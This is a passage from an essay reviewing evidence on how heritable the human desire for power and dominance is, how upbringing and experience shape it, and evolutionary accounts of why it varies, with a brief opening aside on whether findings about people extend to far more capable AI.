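Suppose that the adults in a town can each lift between 40 and 150 kilos. The stronger ones would probably be no keener than the weaker ones to move a grand piano alone, because none of them could do it. This would tell us very little about whether someone who could lift a tonne would want to move pianos. Similarly, a near-zero correlation between intelligence and the desire for power among people gives no reason to expect that a far more capable being would want power, and no good reason to expect that it would not. The positive correlation between intelligence and leadership is just as hard to extend to such a being, since it might level off or even reverse, as Antonakis's results suggest it could.

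Studies of individuals also don't measure what able people can do together. Patel notes that Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but that having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. He adds that individual IQ is only modestly related to income, while a country's average IQ is strongly related to how well the country does. Comparisons between countries are hard to interpret, because richer countries also have better schools and healthier children. A reader commented on Patel's essay that people have different abilities and aims, so they need someone to direct them, and power goes to whoever can do that. The reader suggested that thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI system might be able to cooperate without such a person. Correlations between individual test scores and leadership can't show what those copies would do.

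## How much of the variation is inherited?

Identical twins share nearly all their genes. Researchers have asked thousands of them about obedience, hierarchy between groups and how much they like being in control. Many pairs give similar answers, but many do not. Shared genes may be the reason some pairs agree, but differences within a pair must have other causes.

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait among people in a given population that is associated with genetic differences between them. A heritability of .30, for example, means that about 30 per cent of that variation is associated with genetic differences.

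### Comparing two kinds of twins

Identical twins develop from one fertilised egg and share all their genes. Fraternal twins develop from two eggs and, like other siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time, so if identical twins are more alike in a trait than fraternal twins, researchers using the twin method attribute the extra likeness to genes.

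Twin studies divide the influences on a trait into genes, shared environment and individual environment. The shared environment, such as the parents' opinions or a common school, makes both identical and fraternal twins more alike. The individual environment makes twins differ. It includes experiences that only one twin has, such as a particular friendship, and measurement errors, such as a misread question.

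The correlation between identical twins should therefore equal the whole genetic share plus the shared environment. The correlation between fraternal twins should equal half the genetic share plus the shared environment. Subtracting the second correlation from the first leaves half the genetic share, which gives three formulas that bear the name of the geneticist Douglas Falconer:

- heritability = 2 × (identical correlation − fraternal correlation)
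- shared environment = 2 × fraternal correlation − identical correlation
- individual environment = 1 − identical correlation

The formula assumes that genes have separate effects that add up and that parents don't choose each other for being similar in the trait. Most importantly, it assumes that the experiences that affect the trait are no more similar for identical twins than for fraternal twins. Being dressed alike probably doesn't affect the trait, but if identical twins become more alike because they spend more time together and pick up each other's opinions, the formula counts that similarity as genetic.

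### A large estimate and a tiny one

Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, review an earlier German study that combined twins' own answers with ratings by people who knew them. It produced very different results for right-wing authoritarianism (RWA), the preference for obedience and convention, and social dominance orientation (SDO), the preference for hierarchy between groups. The first two columns below are the twin correlations, and the others follow from Falconer's formulas:

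| Attitude | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Heritability | Shared environment | Individual environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWA | .88 | .60 | .56 | .32 | .12 |
| SDO | .66 | .62 | .08 | .58 | .34 |

For RWA, the difference between the correlations is .28, and doubling it gives a heritability of .56. For SDO, the difference is only .04, so the heritability is .08. Identical twins were quite alike in SDO, but fraternal twins were almost as alike, so by this calculation most of their similarity came from growing up together.

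Other research on SDO has reached a different conclusion. According to Kandler and colleagues' review, genes account for about 30 per cent of the differences in SDO on average, and the shared environment for only about 10 per cent.

Chance may explain much of the gap between the estimates of .08 and .30. *Correlations between social dominance orientation and political attitudes reflect common genetic underpinnings* (Kleppestø, Czajkowski and colleagues, 2019) points out that the earlier findings of almost no heritability all came from one small German sample of 394 twin pairs, 327 of them of the same sex. The heritability formula doubles the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins, so it also doubles any error in that difference. If the 327 pairs had split evenly between identical and fraternal twins, the margin of error around .08 would have run from about −.18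 to .34. That range includes .30, so the two estimates don't really contradict each other.

Kleppestø and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The German twins were 34 years old on average, and heritability estimates tend to rise with age. Germans may also be more reluctant to admit prejudice because of their country's history, which would make their answers less reliable. The second explanation seems weaker, since the researchers had already corrected the German correlations for measurement error.

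### Similar parents and careless answers

People often marry someone who shares their politics, which researchers call assortative mating. In the German study, the correlation between the twins' parents was .45 for RWA and .42 for SDO. When both parents favour obedience, each is more likely to pass on genes that incline people towards it. Fraternal twins then share more than half of the relevant genetic differences. Identical twins already share all of them, so assortative mating can't make them more alike genetically.

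Falconer's formula ignores assortative mating, so it underestimates heritability and overestimates the influence of the shared environment. If assortative mating raised the fraternal twins' genetic overlap from 50 to 60 per cent, the difference between the identical and fraternal twins' correlations would equal 40 per cent of the heritability instead of half. Dividing by .4 instead of .5 would raise the heritability of RWA from .56 to .70, but that of SDO only from .08 to .10. Assortative mating therefore can't explain why the German estimate for SDO is so low.

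Measurement error also lowers heritability estimates. In a twin study, a careless answer counts as individual environment because it makes one twin's score differ from the other's. If half the variation in a questionnaire's scores is noise, both twin correlations and the estimated heritability fall by half, so a true heritability of .60 would look like .30. Studies that don't correct for error, which include most of those behind the usual estimate for SDO, may therefore understate the role of genes. This makes the German result more puzzling, because a corrected estimate should be higher than an uncorrected one.

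### Adding parents, brothers and sisters

Kandler and colleagues' own study includes relatives besides twins, so it can measure some things that researchers have to assume in a simple twin study. It uses data from TwinLife, a German project that picked families at random from population registers. The sample covers 1,440 families with 687 identical and 753 fraternal twin pairs, although in some pairs only one twin answered. It also includes 435 other siblings, 1,173 mothers and 843 fathers. The twins were about 15, 21 or 27 years old.

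Comparing different relatives helps separate one influence from another. A twin shares as many genes with a non-twin brother as with a fraternal twin sister. If she is more like her twin, being the same age must matter, perhaps because the twins have the same friends. The parents' answers show how much they resemble each other and their children.

The parents' answers also help researchers detect passive gene–environment correlation. Suppose a father believes strongly in obedience. He may pass on genes that incline his daughter to the same belief, and he may also take her to a strict church every Sunday. Her genes and her home then both encourage that belief, and researchers can't identify this as a separate influence with a simple twin study.

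This combination accounted for about 17 per cent of the differences in RWA after correction for measurement error. Parents also influenced their children's RWA in ways other than through their genes. Neither effect was detectable for SDO. The individual environment accounted for 37 per cent of the differences in SDO and 14 per cent of those in RWA. For both attitudes, some of the similarity between twins seemed to come from an environment that they did not share with their other siblings.

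Genes explained about the same total share of the variation in social dominance orientation (SDO) and right-wing authoritarianism (RWA), which contradicts the earlier German result. The genetic effects on SDO were additive, while RWA also showed signs of nonadditive effects, in which particular combinations of genes matter.

Kandler and colleagues preregistered the prediction that genes would matter more with age, as people leave home and choose their own friends, news and work. The genetic share of the variation did not differ significantly between the three age groups. The share due to the environment that only twins have in common was larger in the older groups, but only for RWA. The researchers suggest that twins talk more about politics once they can vote. Since the project asked about these attitudes only once, the age groups may also differ because they grew up in different years.

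The weakest part of the study is its questionnaire. It measured each attitude with only four statements, and the answers to them were not very consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of .59 for RWA and .50 for SDO. One SDO statement was "If some groups kept to themselves, we would have fewer problems", and someone might agree with it because they want less conflict, without wanting any group to dominate another. The researchers tried to correct for measurement error statistically, but the corrected models fell short of what they call adequate fit on one of their two measures. The study is therefore better evidence that SDO is heritable than of how heritable it is.

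### The two parts of SDO

In their Norwegian study, Kleppestø and colleagues used the full 16-statement questionnaire. They wrote to a random sample of same-sex twins born between 1945 and 1960, and 1,987 answered, including 335 identical and 321 fraternal pairs in which both twins completed the SDO questions. Heritability was 37 per cent for the domination half of SDO and 24 per cent for the equality half. The family environment had no detectable effect on either half, and heritability did not differ significantly between men and women.

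The researchers also tested whether the same genetic differences affect both halves. They checked whether one twin's score on the first half predicts the other twin's score on the second better in identical pairs than in fraternal ones. The genetic correlation is 0 if the two traits have separate genetic influences and 1 if they have the same ones. Here it was .48, with a margin of error from .28 to .67. Someone who inherits a leaning towards domination is therefore more likely to oppose equality too, but the genetic influences on the two are partly separate.

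The twins also gave their views on six policies: harsher punishments, stricter immigration control, admitting more asylum seekers, stronger trade unions, deporting the Roma, and cutting foreign aid. These views had heritabilities between 20 and 45 per cent. Their average genetic correlation with SDO was .51, while the correlation between individual environmental influences was only .08.

Some argue that SDO only reflects whichever groups people have in mind when they answer. If so, the experiences that change a person's opinion of asylum seekers should also change their SDO score, and the environmental influences on the two should be correlated. The correlation was very weak, but each policy view seems to have been measured with a single question, and random error in the answers counts as individual environment, which would lower the correlation. Kleppestø and colleagues reply that error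 alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because they found an environmental correlation of .37 between the two halves of SDO.

A genetic correlation doesn't mean that any gene directly affects opinions about foreign aid. Someone might inherit a tendency to feel little sympathy, which makes them tolerant of inequality and reluctant to pay for other people's schools.

Two later papers analysed the same Norwegian twins. One of them, *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* (Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues, 2024), estimated heritability at .30 for social dominance orientation (SDO) as a whole and .32 for right-wing authoritarianism (RWA). The shared environment accounted for 30 per cent of the differences in RWA but only 2 per cent of those in SDO. SDO and RWA correlated .30, and their genetic correlation was .74. Multiplying the genetic correlation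 by the square roots of the two heritabilities gives about .23, so genes account for roughly three-quarters of the .30 correlation.

The other paper, *The genetic underpinnings of right-wing authoritarianism and social dominance orientation* (Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues, 2024), compared these attitudes with the five broad personality traits. SDO and RWA shared some genetic influences with openness and agreeableness. But SDO and RWA shared more genetic influences with political opinions than the personality traits did, even after the researchers controlled for the genetic influences on personality. So the inherited part of these attitudes seems to be more specific than a generally disagreeable character. All three papers use the same set of Norwegians in their fifties to seventies, so they count as one piece of evidence.

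### Are dark traits heritable?

Veselka, Aitken Schermer and Vernon (2011), in *Beyond the Big Five*, gave standard dark-triad questionnaires to 358 identical and 98 fraternal pairs of adult twins in Canada and the United States:

| Trait | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Heritability (95% interval) | Shared environment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | .66 | .41 | .40 (.10 to .69) | .24 (0 to .52) |
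| Psychopathy | .58 | .36 | .34 (.01 to .62) | .22 (0 to .54) |
| Machiavellianism | .44 | .44 | .01 (0 to .39) | .44 (.08 to .52) |

The estimates come from a fitted statistical model, so they differ somewhat from what Falconer's formulas would give.

The intervals are too wide to settle most questions, mainly because there were only 98 fraternal pairs. Narcissism could be slightly or highly heritable. The true correlation between fraternal twins in Machiavellianism could easily be anywhere from .26 to .59, and if it were .26, Falconer's formula would give a heritability of .36.

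Veselka and colleagues take seriously the finding that Machiavellianism is barely heritable, because it fits theories that children learn to manipulate people at home. But they measured it with the Mach-IV, which overlaps so much with measures of psychopathy that it would be strange for psychopathy to have a heritability of .34 and Machiavellianism almost none. A sample of 98 twin pairs is weak evidence that Machiavellianism is learned and not inherited.

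Evidence on psychopathy is much stronger. Slawinski, Carsten and colleagues (2018), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Psychopathy*, found 52 twin studies and pooled the 16 samples that did not overlap. In general, genes and the individual environment explained differences in psychopathy, and the shared environment did not. Genes accounted for more of the differences among women than among men. The shared environment mattered for callousness and manipulation in childhood and adolescence, but not in adulthood.

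### The wish to lead, and leading

The best-known evidence on personal dominance comes from twins separated early in life by adoption or family trouble. Identical twins reared apart share their genes but not a home, so the correlation between them is itself an estimate of heritability. In 1988 the Minnesota psychologist Auke Tellegen and colleagues published questionnaire results for 44 such pairs, alongside larger groups of twins who had grown up together. One scale measured "social potency", which covers being forceful, persuading people and enjoying leadership. Identical twins reared apart correlated .56 on this scale. Using all the twins, the study estimated heritability at about .54 for social potency and about .44 for aggression.

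These figures are higher than the usual ones for SDO. But with 44 pairs, the true correlation for social potency could be anywhere from about .32 to .73. Separated twins may also have grown up in similar homes or met before the researchers found them, and either would make them more alike for reasons other than genes.

Holding leadership roles seems to be less heritable than wanting them. In 2006, Richard Arvey and colleagues compared the leadership positions that 238 identical and 188 fraternal male twins had held, and estimated heritability at 30 per cent. A later study of women gave an estimate of 32 per cent. In 2013, Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and colleagues estimated 24 per cent from a different American sample.

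We can learn little from these estimates about who wants power, because an inherited talent for arithmetic or a commanding voice might help someone become a manager even if they are reluctant to. Arvey and colleagues found that some of the genetic influence on leading also affected social potency. This overlap could reflect an inherited wish to lead or an inherited confidence that makes employers notice people.

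### Adopted children and the search for genes

Twin studies have attracted persistent criticism, mostly because identical twins may have more similar lives than fraternal twins. Kleppestø and colleagues cite research that directly tested whether this affects heritability estimates for political ideology and found little or no effect. Nobody seems to have run the same test for the wish to dominate other people.

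Adoption studies avoid the problem, because adopted children can resemble their birth parents only through genes or through what happened before the adoption. In 1998 Robert Plomin and colleagues reported on the personalities of 240 adopted 16-year-olds in Colorado. The critic Joseph (2013) emphasises in *The Lost Study* that their scores correlated on average only .01 with those of their birth parents, which suggests no genetic influence. Plomin's team combined this finding with twin studies, estimated an average heritability of 14 per cent, and proposed that nonadditive effects were responsible.

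The nonadditive explanation is plausible. If a trait depends on a particular combination of genes, a parent passes on only half of the combination, so it rarely survives in a child, while identical twins share all of it. The Minnesota results for social potency fit this pattern. Identical twins who grew up together were very similar and fraternal twins were hardly alike at all, whereas if the genes' effects simply added up, fraternal twins would be at least half as alike as identical twins. But the same pattern could appear if fraternal twins make a point of being different, with one taking charge because the other hangs back. Joseph is right that nonadditive genes are a convenient explanation when the parents' results are near zero. The Colorado study also compared teenagers with adults, and people's scores change as they grow up.

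Genome-wide studies check hundreds of thousands of places where people's DNA commonly differs and look for versions that are more frequent in people who score higher on a trait. In 2014 Peter Hatemi and colleagues did this for political ideology in about 11,000 Australians and Swedes and found no single variant that passed the usual statistical threshold. De Neve's team linked one variant to holding a leadership role, but testing one chosen gene in a few thousand people is a poor method, and such findings often fail to replicate.

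A 2022 study of about 250,000 people in the UK Biobank, led by Zhaoli Song, found several regions of DNA associated with holding a managerial or supervisory job. Each had a tiny effect, and all the common variants together explained far less of the difference between people than twin studies attribute to genes. No single gene determines who becomes a leader, and these results could not be used to predict who will become a director.

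### A missing study

There seems to be no twin study of the need for power (nPower), the motive that psychologists score from people's stories. This is a serious gap because story scores correlate only weakly with questionnaire scores, so we can infer little about the heritability of one from the heritability of the other.

The work involved may explain the gap. A person's own nPower scores a week apart correlate only about .60. If nPower has a heritability of .40 and the shared environment plays no part, this noise would shrink the expected correlations to .24 for identical twins and .12 for fraternal ones. Detecting that difference with reasonable confidence would take roughly 1,000 pairs of each kind. At the usual speed, an expert would need between 800 and 2,000 hours to score six stories from each of those 4,000 people by hand. Automatic coding removes most of that work, and a twin registry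 could collect the stories online.

### What heritability doesn't show

A heritability of .30 for SDO means that genetic differences account for 30 per cent of the variation in scores across a group of people. It doesn't mean that 30 per cent of one person's score comes from their genes, because a single person has no variation to divide up. Genes and environment produce a person's score together, as width and length produce a rectangle's area, so the score can't be split into a share from each.

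High heritability doesn't make a trait fixed. Short-sightedness is highly heritable, but glasses correct it. People's social dominance orientation (SDO) scores rise when researchers give them a dominant position.

A trait can have a strong genetic basis and still have low heritability. Almost everyone is born with two hands, so most differences in the number of hands come from accidents. If everyone inherited the same wish for respect, its heritability would be zero.

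Heritability within one country can't explain differences between countries. Kleppestø and colleagues found no effect of the family environment on SDO among Norwegian twins, but they all lived in the same fairly equal society. Dominant groups in more unequal countries tend to score higher on SDO, and Kleppestø and colleagues think a study of twins from many countries would probably have found an effect of the national environment.

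Genes can also work through people's choices. A young man with a slight inherited taste for hierarchy might join the police, and years of giving orders to strangers might strengthen it. An identical twin is more likely than a fraternal twin to make the same choice, so the influence of police work counts as genetic in twin studies. If the police stopped recruiting, the heritability of social dominance orientation in that country could fall without any change in people's genes.

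## What do upbringing and experience contribute?

Genes account for about a third of the differences in how much people favour hierarchy between groups, and perhaps half in how much they like being in charge. Much of the rest comes from upbringing and later experience, but researchers can't tell from twin studies which experiences matter. To find out, they have to measure specific ones, such as how strict a person's parents were or what job she took, and see whether these are associated with a stronger or weaker wish for power.

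### What parents let children get away with

David McClelland thought that people acquire their need for power (nPower) through early rewards. A toddler who shouts until her father puts down his newspaper discovers that she can affect another person, and enjoys it. If this happens often, she starts looking for chances to do it again. If he always sends her to her room, she gets only frustration and eventually stops trying. McClelland believed that children learn most of this before they can talk. Other psychologists think this learning starts at age one or even three, according to *Stability of and Changes in Implicit Motives* (Denzinger and Brandstätter, 2018), a review of 39 studies.

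McClelland could test his theory because other researchers had interviewed mothers of five-year-olds in the Boston area in 1951. The mothers answered questions about how they and their husbands were raising their children, according to McClelland and Franz's *Life Patterns Project*. The original study covered 379 children. McClelland's *Follow-Up of the Children of the Patterns of Child Rearing Subjects, 1977-1978* reports that his team found and retested 118 of them at age 30 or 31, 40 from working-class families and 78 from middle-class ones.

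McClelland and Pilon reported in 1983 that adults with a high nPower tended to have mothers who had been permissive about their children's sexual and aggressive behaviour in the first years of life. Strict toilet training and feeding by the clock were associated with a high need for achievement. The results for affiliation were less clear, but children whose mothers had not responded to their crying tended to become adults who feared rejection.

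The mothers gave their answers about 26 years before their children wrote the stories, so the adults' motives can't have influenced those answers. But the analysis covered at most 118 people, and in a group that size any correlation below about .18 is hard to tell from chance. The interviews also covered many practices. Comparing 20 practices with three motives, for example, would produce about three apparent links in 60 comparisons by chance alone. The sample may have been unusual too. *Follow-up of patterns of child rearing subjects*, an archive record, notes that everyone retested still lived in New England, so the study missed anyone who had left to make a career elsewhere.

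Even a real link might not be an effect of parenting. A mother who doesn't mind her son fighting may be forceful herself, and he may have inherited her forcefulness. Or he may have been such a fierce child that she gave up trying to stop him.

### Sixty-six German children

*The role of parenting style for the development of the implicit power motive in children*, by Kerpen, Busch and colleagues (2024), comes closest to repeating the Boston study. Parents of six- and seven-year-olds reported how often they behaved in authoritarian ways, such as refusing to make an exception in order to show who was in charge. The children made up stories aloud about six pictures, including one of two children playing with an empty cardboard box. About three years and eight months later, the 66 children still in the study told stories again and rated how controlling their parent was.

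Children whose parents were more authoritarian at the start of the study had lower nPower at about ten (r = −.27). Among 100 children in the stricter half of homes, about 41 would be in the upper half on nPower, compared with 50 if strictness and nPower were unrelated. With so few children, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.03 to −.48. The link appeared only among children who felt at least moderately controlled. Warmth and praise made no detectable difference.

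Like the Boston study, this one links a stronger power motive to parents who controlled their children less. Other results fit the theory poorly. Strict parenting at the age of six was unrelated to nPower at six, although McClelland thought the motive formed before children could talk. The highest scores at ten came from children who felt controlled by parents who described themselves as lenient. Kerpen and colleagues suggest that children with a strong power motive may be quicker to notice when someone is controlling them.

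Children's nPower at six was almost unrelated to their nPower at ten (r = .02). Either the motive changes a great deal during primary school, or the stories mostly capture a child's mood on the day. If they mostly capture mood, it is hard to see how parenting could predict the scores. The researchers had not registered their predictions in advance, and 54 of the 120 families they could have followed dropped out, mostly because of the pandemic. The evidence that lenient parenting affects nPower comes from two small studies that measured leniency differently.

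### Younger brothers and sisters

Upbringing may affect how people use power more than how much they want it. In *Responsibility and the Power Motive in Women and Men* (1985), David Winter and Nicole Barenbaum scored people's stories for responsibility as well as power, looking for characters who feel obliged to do something or worry about the consequences of their actions. Among people high in nPower, those who also scored high in responsibility tended to seek influence in socially accepted ways, such as holding office, while those who scored low in responsibility were more likely to drink heavily, fight or take reckless risks.

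Winter and Barenbaum also treated having younger siblings as a sign of early training in responsibility, because older children often have to look after younger ones. High nPower again went with responsible behaviour in people who had younger siblings, and with reckless behaviour in those who did not. Looking after younger siblings may have taught them that influencing people includes protecting them.

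Birth order is better evidence than parenting in one respect, because children don't choose whether to have a younger sibling, and the sibling's arrival has little to do with the older child's genes. But parents who stop at one child may differ from parents who have four, so the best comparison would be between older and younger siblings in the same family. Most of the evidence also comes from Winter and his collaborators. Activity inhibition, the count of negations in people's stories, gives some indirect support because, like having younger siblings, it separates restrained from reckless forms of the power motive.

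### Does the motive fade with age?

If early childhood fixed the power motive, it should change little in adults. Denzinger and Brandstätter collected studies that compared people of different ages:

| Participants | Power motive in older people |
|---|---|
| 735 adults aged 20 to 80 | Lower |
| 153 adults, aged 25 to 40 or 65 to 87 | Lower |
| 428 students aged 18 to 36 | Slightly lower (r = −.11) |
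| 322 students aged 18 to 35 | No clear difference |
| 201 adults aged 20 to 66 | No clear difference |
| 108 adults, aged 18 to 32 or 54 to 86 | No clear difference |
| American national samples in 1957 and 1976 | Highest among men aged 35 to 54, for "hope for power" |

The largest study covering all of adulthood found that the power motive declined with age. Smaller studies often found no change, as one would expect if the decline were modest. But people of different ages grew up in different times. A man of 70 may have a weaker power motive than his grandson because he is older or because of how people raised boys when he was young.

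The two American surveys help separate these explanations. In both, hope for power, the part of the motive concerned with gaining influence rather than the fear of losing it, was highest among middle-aged men. The middle-aged men of 1957 were born between about 1903 and 1922, and those of 1976 between about 1922 and 1941. Since two generations showed the same peak, it probably has more to do with men's stage of life than with when they were born.

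Men at that age often have the most authority at work and children at home. Some researchers therefore think that motives adapt to people's roles. Others attribute the later decline to ageing itself, because older people react less strongly to emotional rewards and their hormones change. Neither explanation accounts for the results of a study by Carol Franz, who tested 48 adults twice, ten years apart, as they approached midlife. The men's nPower fell and the women's did not, though with so few people that result could easily be chance.

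### Jobs that reward influence

Work could strengthen the motive in the same way as a parent who gives in. In a 1994 study, Sharon Jenkins followed 62 college-educated women for 14 years. nPower rose among women whose jobs gave them regular chances to influence others, such as teachers and psychotherapists, and fell among women in other jobs. If she is right, a quiet graduate who drifts into teaching may come to enjoy having thirty people listen to her.

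This result may instead have arisen because women whose interest in influence was already growing chose those jobs, or because the scores reflected how the women felt at the time. In an experiment by Wiemers and colleagues, people who had just given a filmed talk to a panel of stony-faced judges wrote more power imagery than before, but no more achievement or affiliation imagery. A teacher who writes her stories after a difficult lesson may be in a similar state. Nobody seems to have repeated Jenkins's study with a larger group.

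Researchers have also tried to change motives deliberately. In 1969 McClelland and Winter reported that a course meant to strengthen the need for achievement also raised the nPower of its 49 participants, who were more active in business two years later. But McClelland later suggested that such courses might work mainly by making people better at managing their lives. If so, the participants could have become more active in business without wanting influence any more than before.

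### Does having status make people want more?

Evidence suggests that gaining status makes people want it more, rather than satisfying the desire. In *The Possession of High Status Strengthens the Status Motive* (2020), Anderson, Hildreth and Sharps report five studies, four of them preregistered. People with higher status in their own groups wanted high status more than people with lower status did. Because this could simply mean that ambitious people rise, the researchers also randomly assigned some participants high status and others low status. Those given high status wanted it more.

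They attributed this partly to confidence. People who have status think they can keep it or get it again, so it seems worth wanting. A new deputy head who expected to be ignored in meetings may find that her colleagues listen, and start to think about the headship. A teacher whose colleagues always pass her over may conclude that she never cared about status. This supports the earlier suggestion that people with almost no chance of high status come to want it less.

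Because these studies assigned status at random, they are the best evidence that experience changes what people want in this area, although the status they gave lasted minutes rather than the years of a headship. They also measured the wish for status by asking people, so they don't show that having status raises nPower. Status is different from control over others. Lammers and colleagues found that people who gained freedom from other people's control wanted power less. A promotion might therefore reduce a person's wish for power by freeing her from her boss, but strengthen her wish for status by showing her that she can succeed.

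### Who is willing to play politics?

Anderson, Hildreth and Sharps also found that upper-class people wanted status more than working-class people, partly because they already had more of it. In *Who Wants to Get to the Top?* (2016), Peter Belmi and Kristin Laurin gave a different reason for class differences. Across eight studies, people from lower social classes were less inclined to seek positions of power, mainly because they were reluctant to use political means, such as flattering the right people or making friends for advantage. When they could reach the position by working hard and helping others, the class difference shrank.

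Suppose an electrician's daughter works for an insurance company and would like to run its northern branch, but decides not to apply after learning that the last three branch managers all played golf with the regional director. Her manager may think she lacks ambition, when in fact she dislikes the golf. A questionnaire about wanting to lead might give the same false impression, because people probably think about how one becomes a leader when they answer it.

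Both explanations could be true, and each comes from several studies by one team. The class difference is an average, and many wealthy people dislike office politics. Belmi and Laurin's findings do not show that growing up poor causes the reluctance, since people from different classes differ in many other ways, including the genes and opinions they get from their parents.

### What happens when twins go to different schools

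People who spend longer in education tend to score lower on right-wing authoritarianism (RWA), but this may reflect their family background rather than an effect of education itself. Petrova (2026), in *How a twin study untangled the surprising roots of authoritarian political beliefs*, describes how Nikolai Haahjem Eftedal and colleagues tested this in 1,284 Norwegian twins aged 55 to 70. If education itself lowers RWA, a twin who went to university should score lower than an identical twin who left after secondary school.

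The researchers estimated that the home the twins had shared accounted for 47 per cent of the link between more education and lower RWA. Genes accounted for another 25 per cent, although that figure was not statistically significant. The remaining 28 per cent, which came from experiences the twins did not share, could be an effect of education.

The family's social class explained only about 15 per cent of the home's contribution. Parents' opinions, the books in the house or the neighbourhood may explain more. The researchers also tested the theory that graduates are less authoritarian because higher incomes make them feel secure, and found no support for it.

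Even the remaining 28 per cent may not be an effect of education. Identical twins can differ before they leave school, and the more curious one may both stay on longer and question authority more. But errors in the data could also make the estimate too low, because identical twins usually have similar amounts of schooling, and misremembering a year or two can hide much of the real difference between them. The study did not record what people had studied, which may matter, since French law students are less egalitarian than students of social science.

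The study is much larger than those on nPower and parenting, but it covers one generation in one country, and it concerns attitudes to authority rather than the wish to have it. Its method would suit the other questions well. If teaching strengthens the power motive, a teacher should have a higher nPower than her identical twin who became an accountant, and the gap should be smaller or absent in stories the twins wrote before they started work.

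## Why has natural selection not made everyone equally eager for power?

People differ in how strongly power attracts them, partly because they differ in their genes. This is odd, because natural selection tends to remove genetic differences that affect how many children people have.

High rank seems to have brought more children. In 2016 Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi pooled studies of men in 33 non-industrial societies and found that status correlated .19 with reproductive success. Suppose that eagerness for power helped people gain status and had a heritability of .30. Suppose also that the parents of each generation, counted once for every child, were on average a twentieth of a standard deviation more eager than their generation as a whole. Animal breeders multiply the heritability by this difference to predict how far the average will move, which here gives a rise of .015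 standard deviations per generation. Over 10,000 years, or about 400 generations, the average would rise by six standard deviations. The average person would then be as eager for power as the eight or so most eager people in the world today. The gene variants behind that eagerness should also have spread until nearly everyone had them, which would have left people much more alike.

Biologists have proposed several answers, each of which drops a different assumption from this calculation.

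### Perhaps it made no difference

The simplest answer is that eagerness for power had no overall effect on how many children people had. An ambitious man might gain land and wives but also make enemies who kill him at 30. If the gains and losses cancelled out, the genetic variants involved would have become common or rare by chance. This explanation, called selective neutrality, predicts that personality is unrelated to survival and reproduction.

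*The evolution of personality disorders*, a 2023 review, rejects the idea that personality differences have no effect on survival or reproduction, because studies of many species, including humans, have linked personality to survival, mating and reproduction. *Molecular Signatures of Natural Selection for Polymorphic Genes* (2016), a review of genes that affect brain chemistry, gives more weight to chance. The human genome has about eight million places where the rarer version has a frequency above 5 per cent, and selection could hardly maintain variation at so many. The 2016 review also suggests that the costs and benefits of any trait may roughly balance across the normal range.

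A link between personality and family size doesn't by itself refute neutrality, because the link may not be genetic. Among the Ache of Paraguay, who have large families and little contraception, extraverts had more children than introverts, but *Heritability and Fitness Correlates of Personality in the Ache* (2013) found no sign that the genetic differences behind extraversion were associated with having more children. Good nutrition in boyhood, for example, might make a man both more outgoing and more likely to have many children, but he wouldn't pass that advantage on genetically.

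### A steady supply of mutations

A second possibility is that selection removes the differences but mutation keeps creating new ones. Each person is born with about 70 mutations that neither parent inherited. Most do nothing or a little harm. Some affect behaviour, because about half of human genes play a part in the nervous system. Selection quickly removes a mutation that kills children, but one that slightly reduces a person's chances of surviving or reproducing can last for many generations. So people always differ in how many mildly harmful variants they carry.

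Researchers can test this account with DNA. Selection keeps harmful variants rare, so common variants should explain little of the heritable variation. Inbreeding should also shift the power motive in one direction. Many harmful variants have little effect on someone who also has a working copy of the gene. But distant cousins may both carry the same faulty copy, inherited from a shared ancestor, and both may pass it to their child. If such mutations tend to make people timid, the children of distant cousins should on average be slightly more timid than other people.

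Verweij and colleagues (2012), in *Maintenance of genetic variation in human personality*, tested both predictions in more than 8,000 people who had taken Robert Cloninger's personality questionnaire. Common genetic variants explained on average only 7.2 per cent of the differences between people, compared with the roughly 30 per cent that family studies found for all genetic influences. More inbred people had less socially desirable scores on three of the four dimensions. They were more fearful of harm, less drawn to novelty and less responsive to social rewards. Verweij and colleagues concluded that the results were consistent with a balance between mutation and selection.

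A newer test gives weaker support. In *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality*, Fieder and Huber (2026) studied about 7,800 people who were 1957 graduates of Wisconsin high schools or their siblings. People one standard deviation higher in inbreeding were .026 to .042 standard deviations lower in openness, depending on which of five measures of inbreeding was used, so inbreeding explained less than 0.2% of the variation in openness. Agreeableness and conscientiousness were also slightly lower on most measures. Extraversion, the trait closest to eagerness for power because it includes assertiveness, was lower too, but not reliably after the researchers corrected for having run 25 tests.

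Fieder and Huber controlled for sex, birth year and ancestry but not for upbringing. Children of distant cousins may well have grown up more often in small, close-knit farming communities, which could make them less open to new things even if mutations had no effect.

It is also hard to say which way mutations would push the wish for power. If the Wisconsin results are right, mutations make people slightly more quarrelsome and perhaps slightly less assertive. Someone with both traits might want more power than average or less.

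### When fighting pays

The rewards of a domineering manner may depend on how many other people have one. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price started to analyse such cases with game theory, and the best-known example is the Hawk–Dove game. Two animals meet over some prize, such as a carcass. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A Dove puts on a display but retreats if the other attacks. Suppose the prize is worth 4 and an injury costs 10, both measured in effects on the number of offspring:

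| Average payoff to | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| A Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| A Dove | 0 | 2 |

When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize, worth 4 points, or losing 10 points from injury, so each averages −3. When two Doves meet, each gets the prize half the time.

In a population of Doves, a lone Hawk gains 4 per meeting while the Doves gain 2, so Hawks multiply. If 70 per cent of the animals were Hawks, a Hawk would average −0.9 and a Dove 0.6, so Hawks would decline. At 40 per cent, a Hawk averages 0.4 × −3 + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2, and a Dove averages 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Neither type then has an advantage, and if chance moves the share away from 40 per cent, selection brings it back. Every animal would do better if all were Doves, because each would then gain 2 per meeting.

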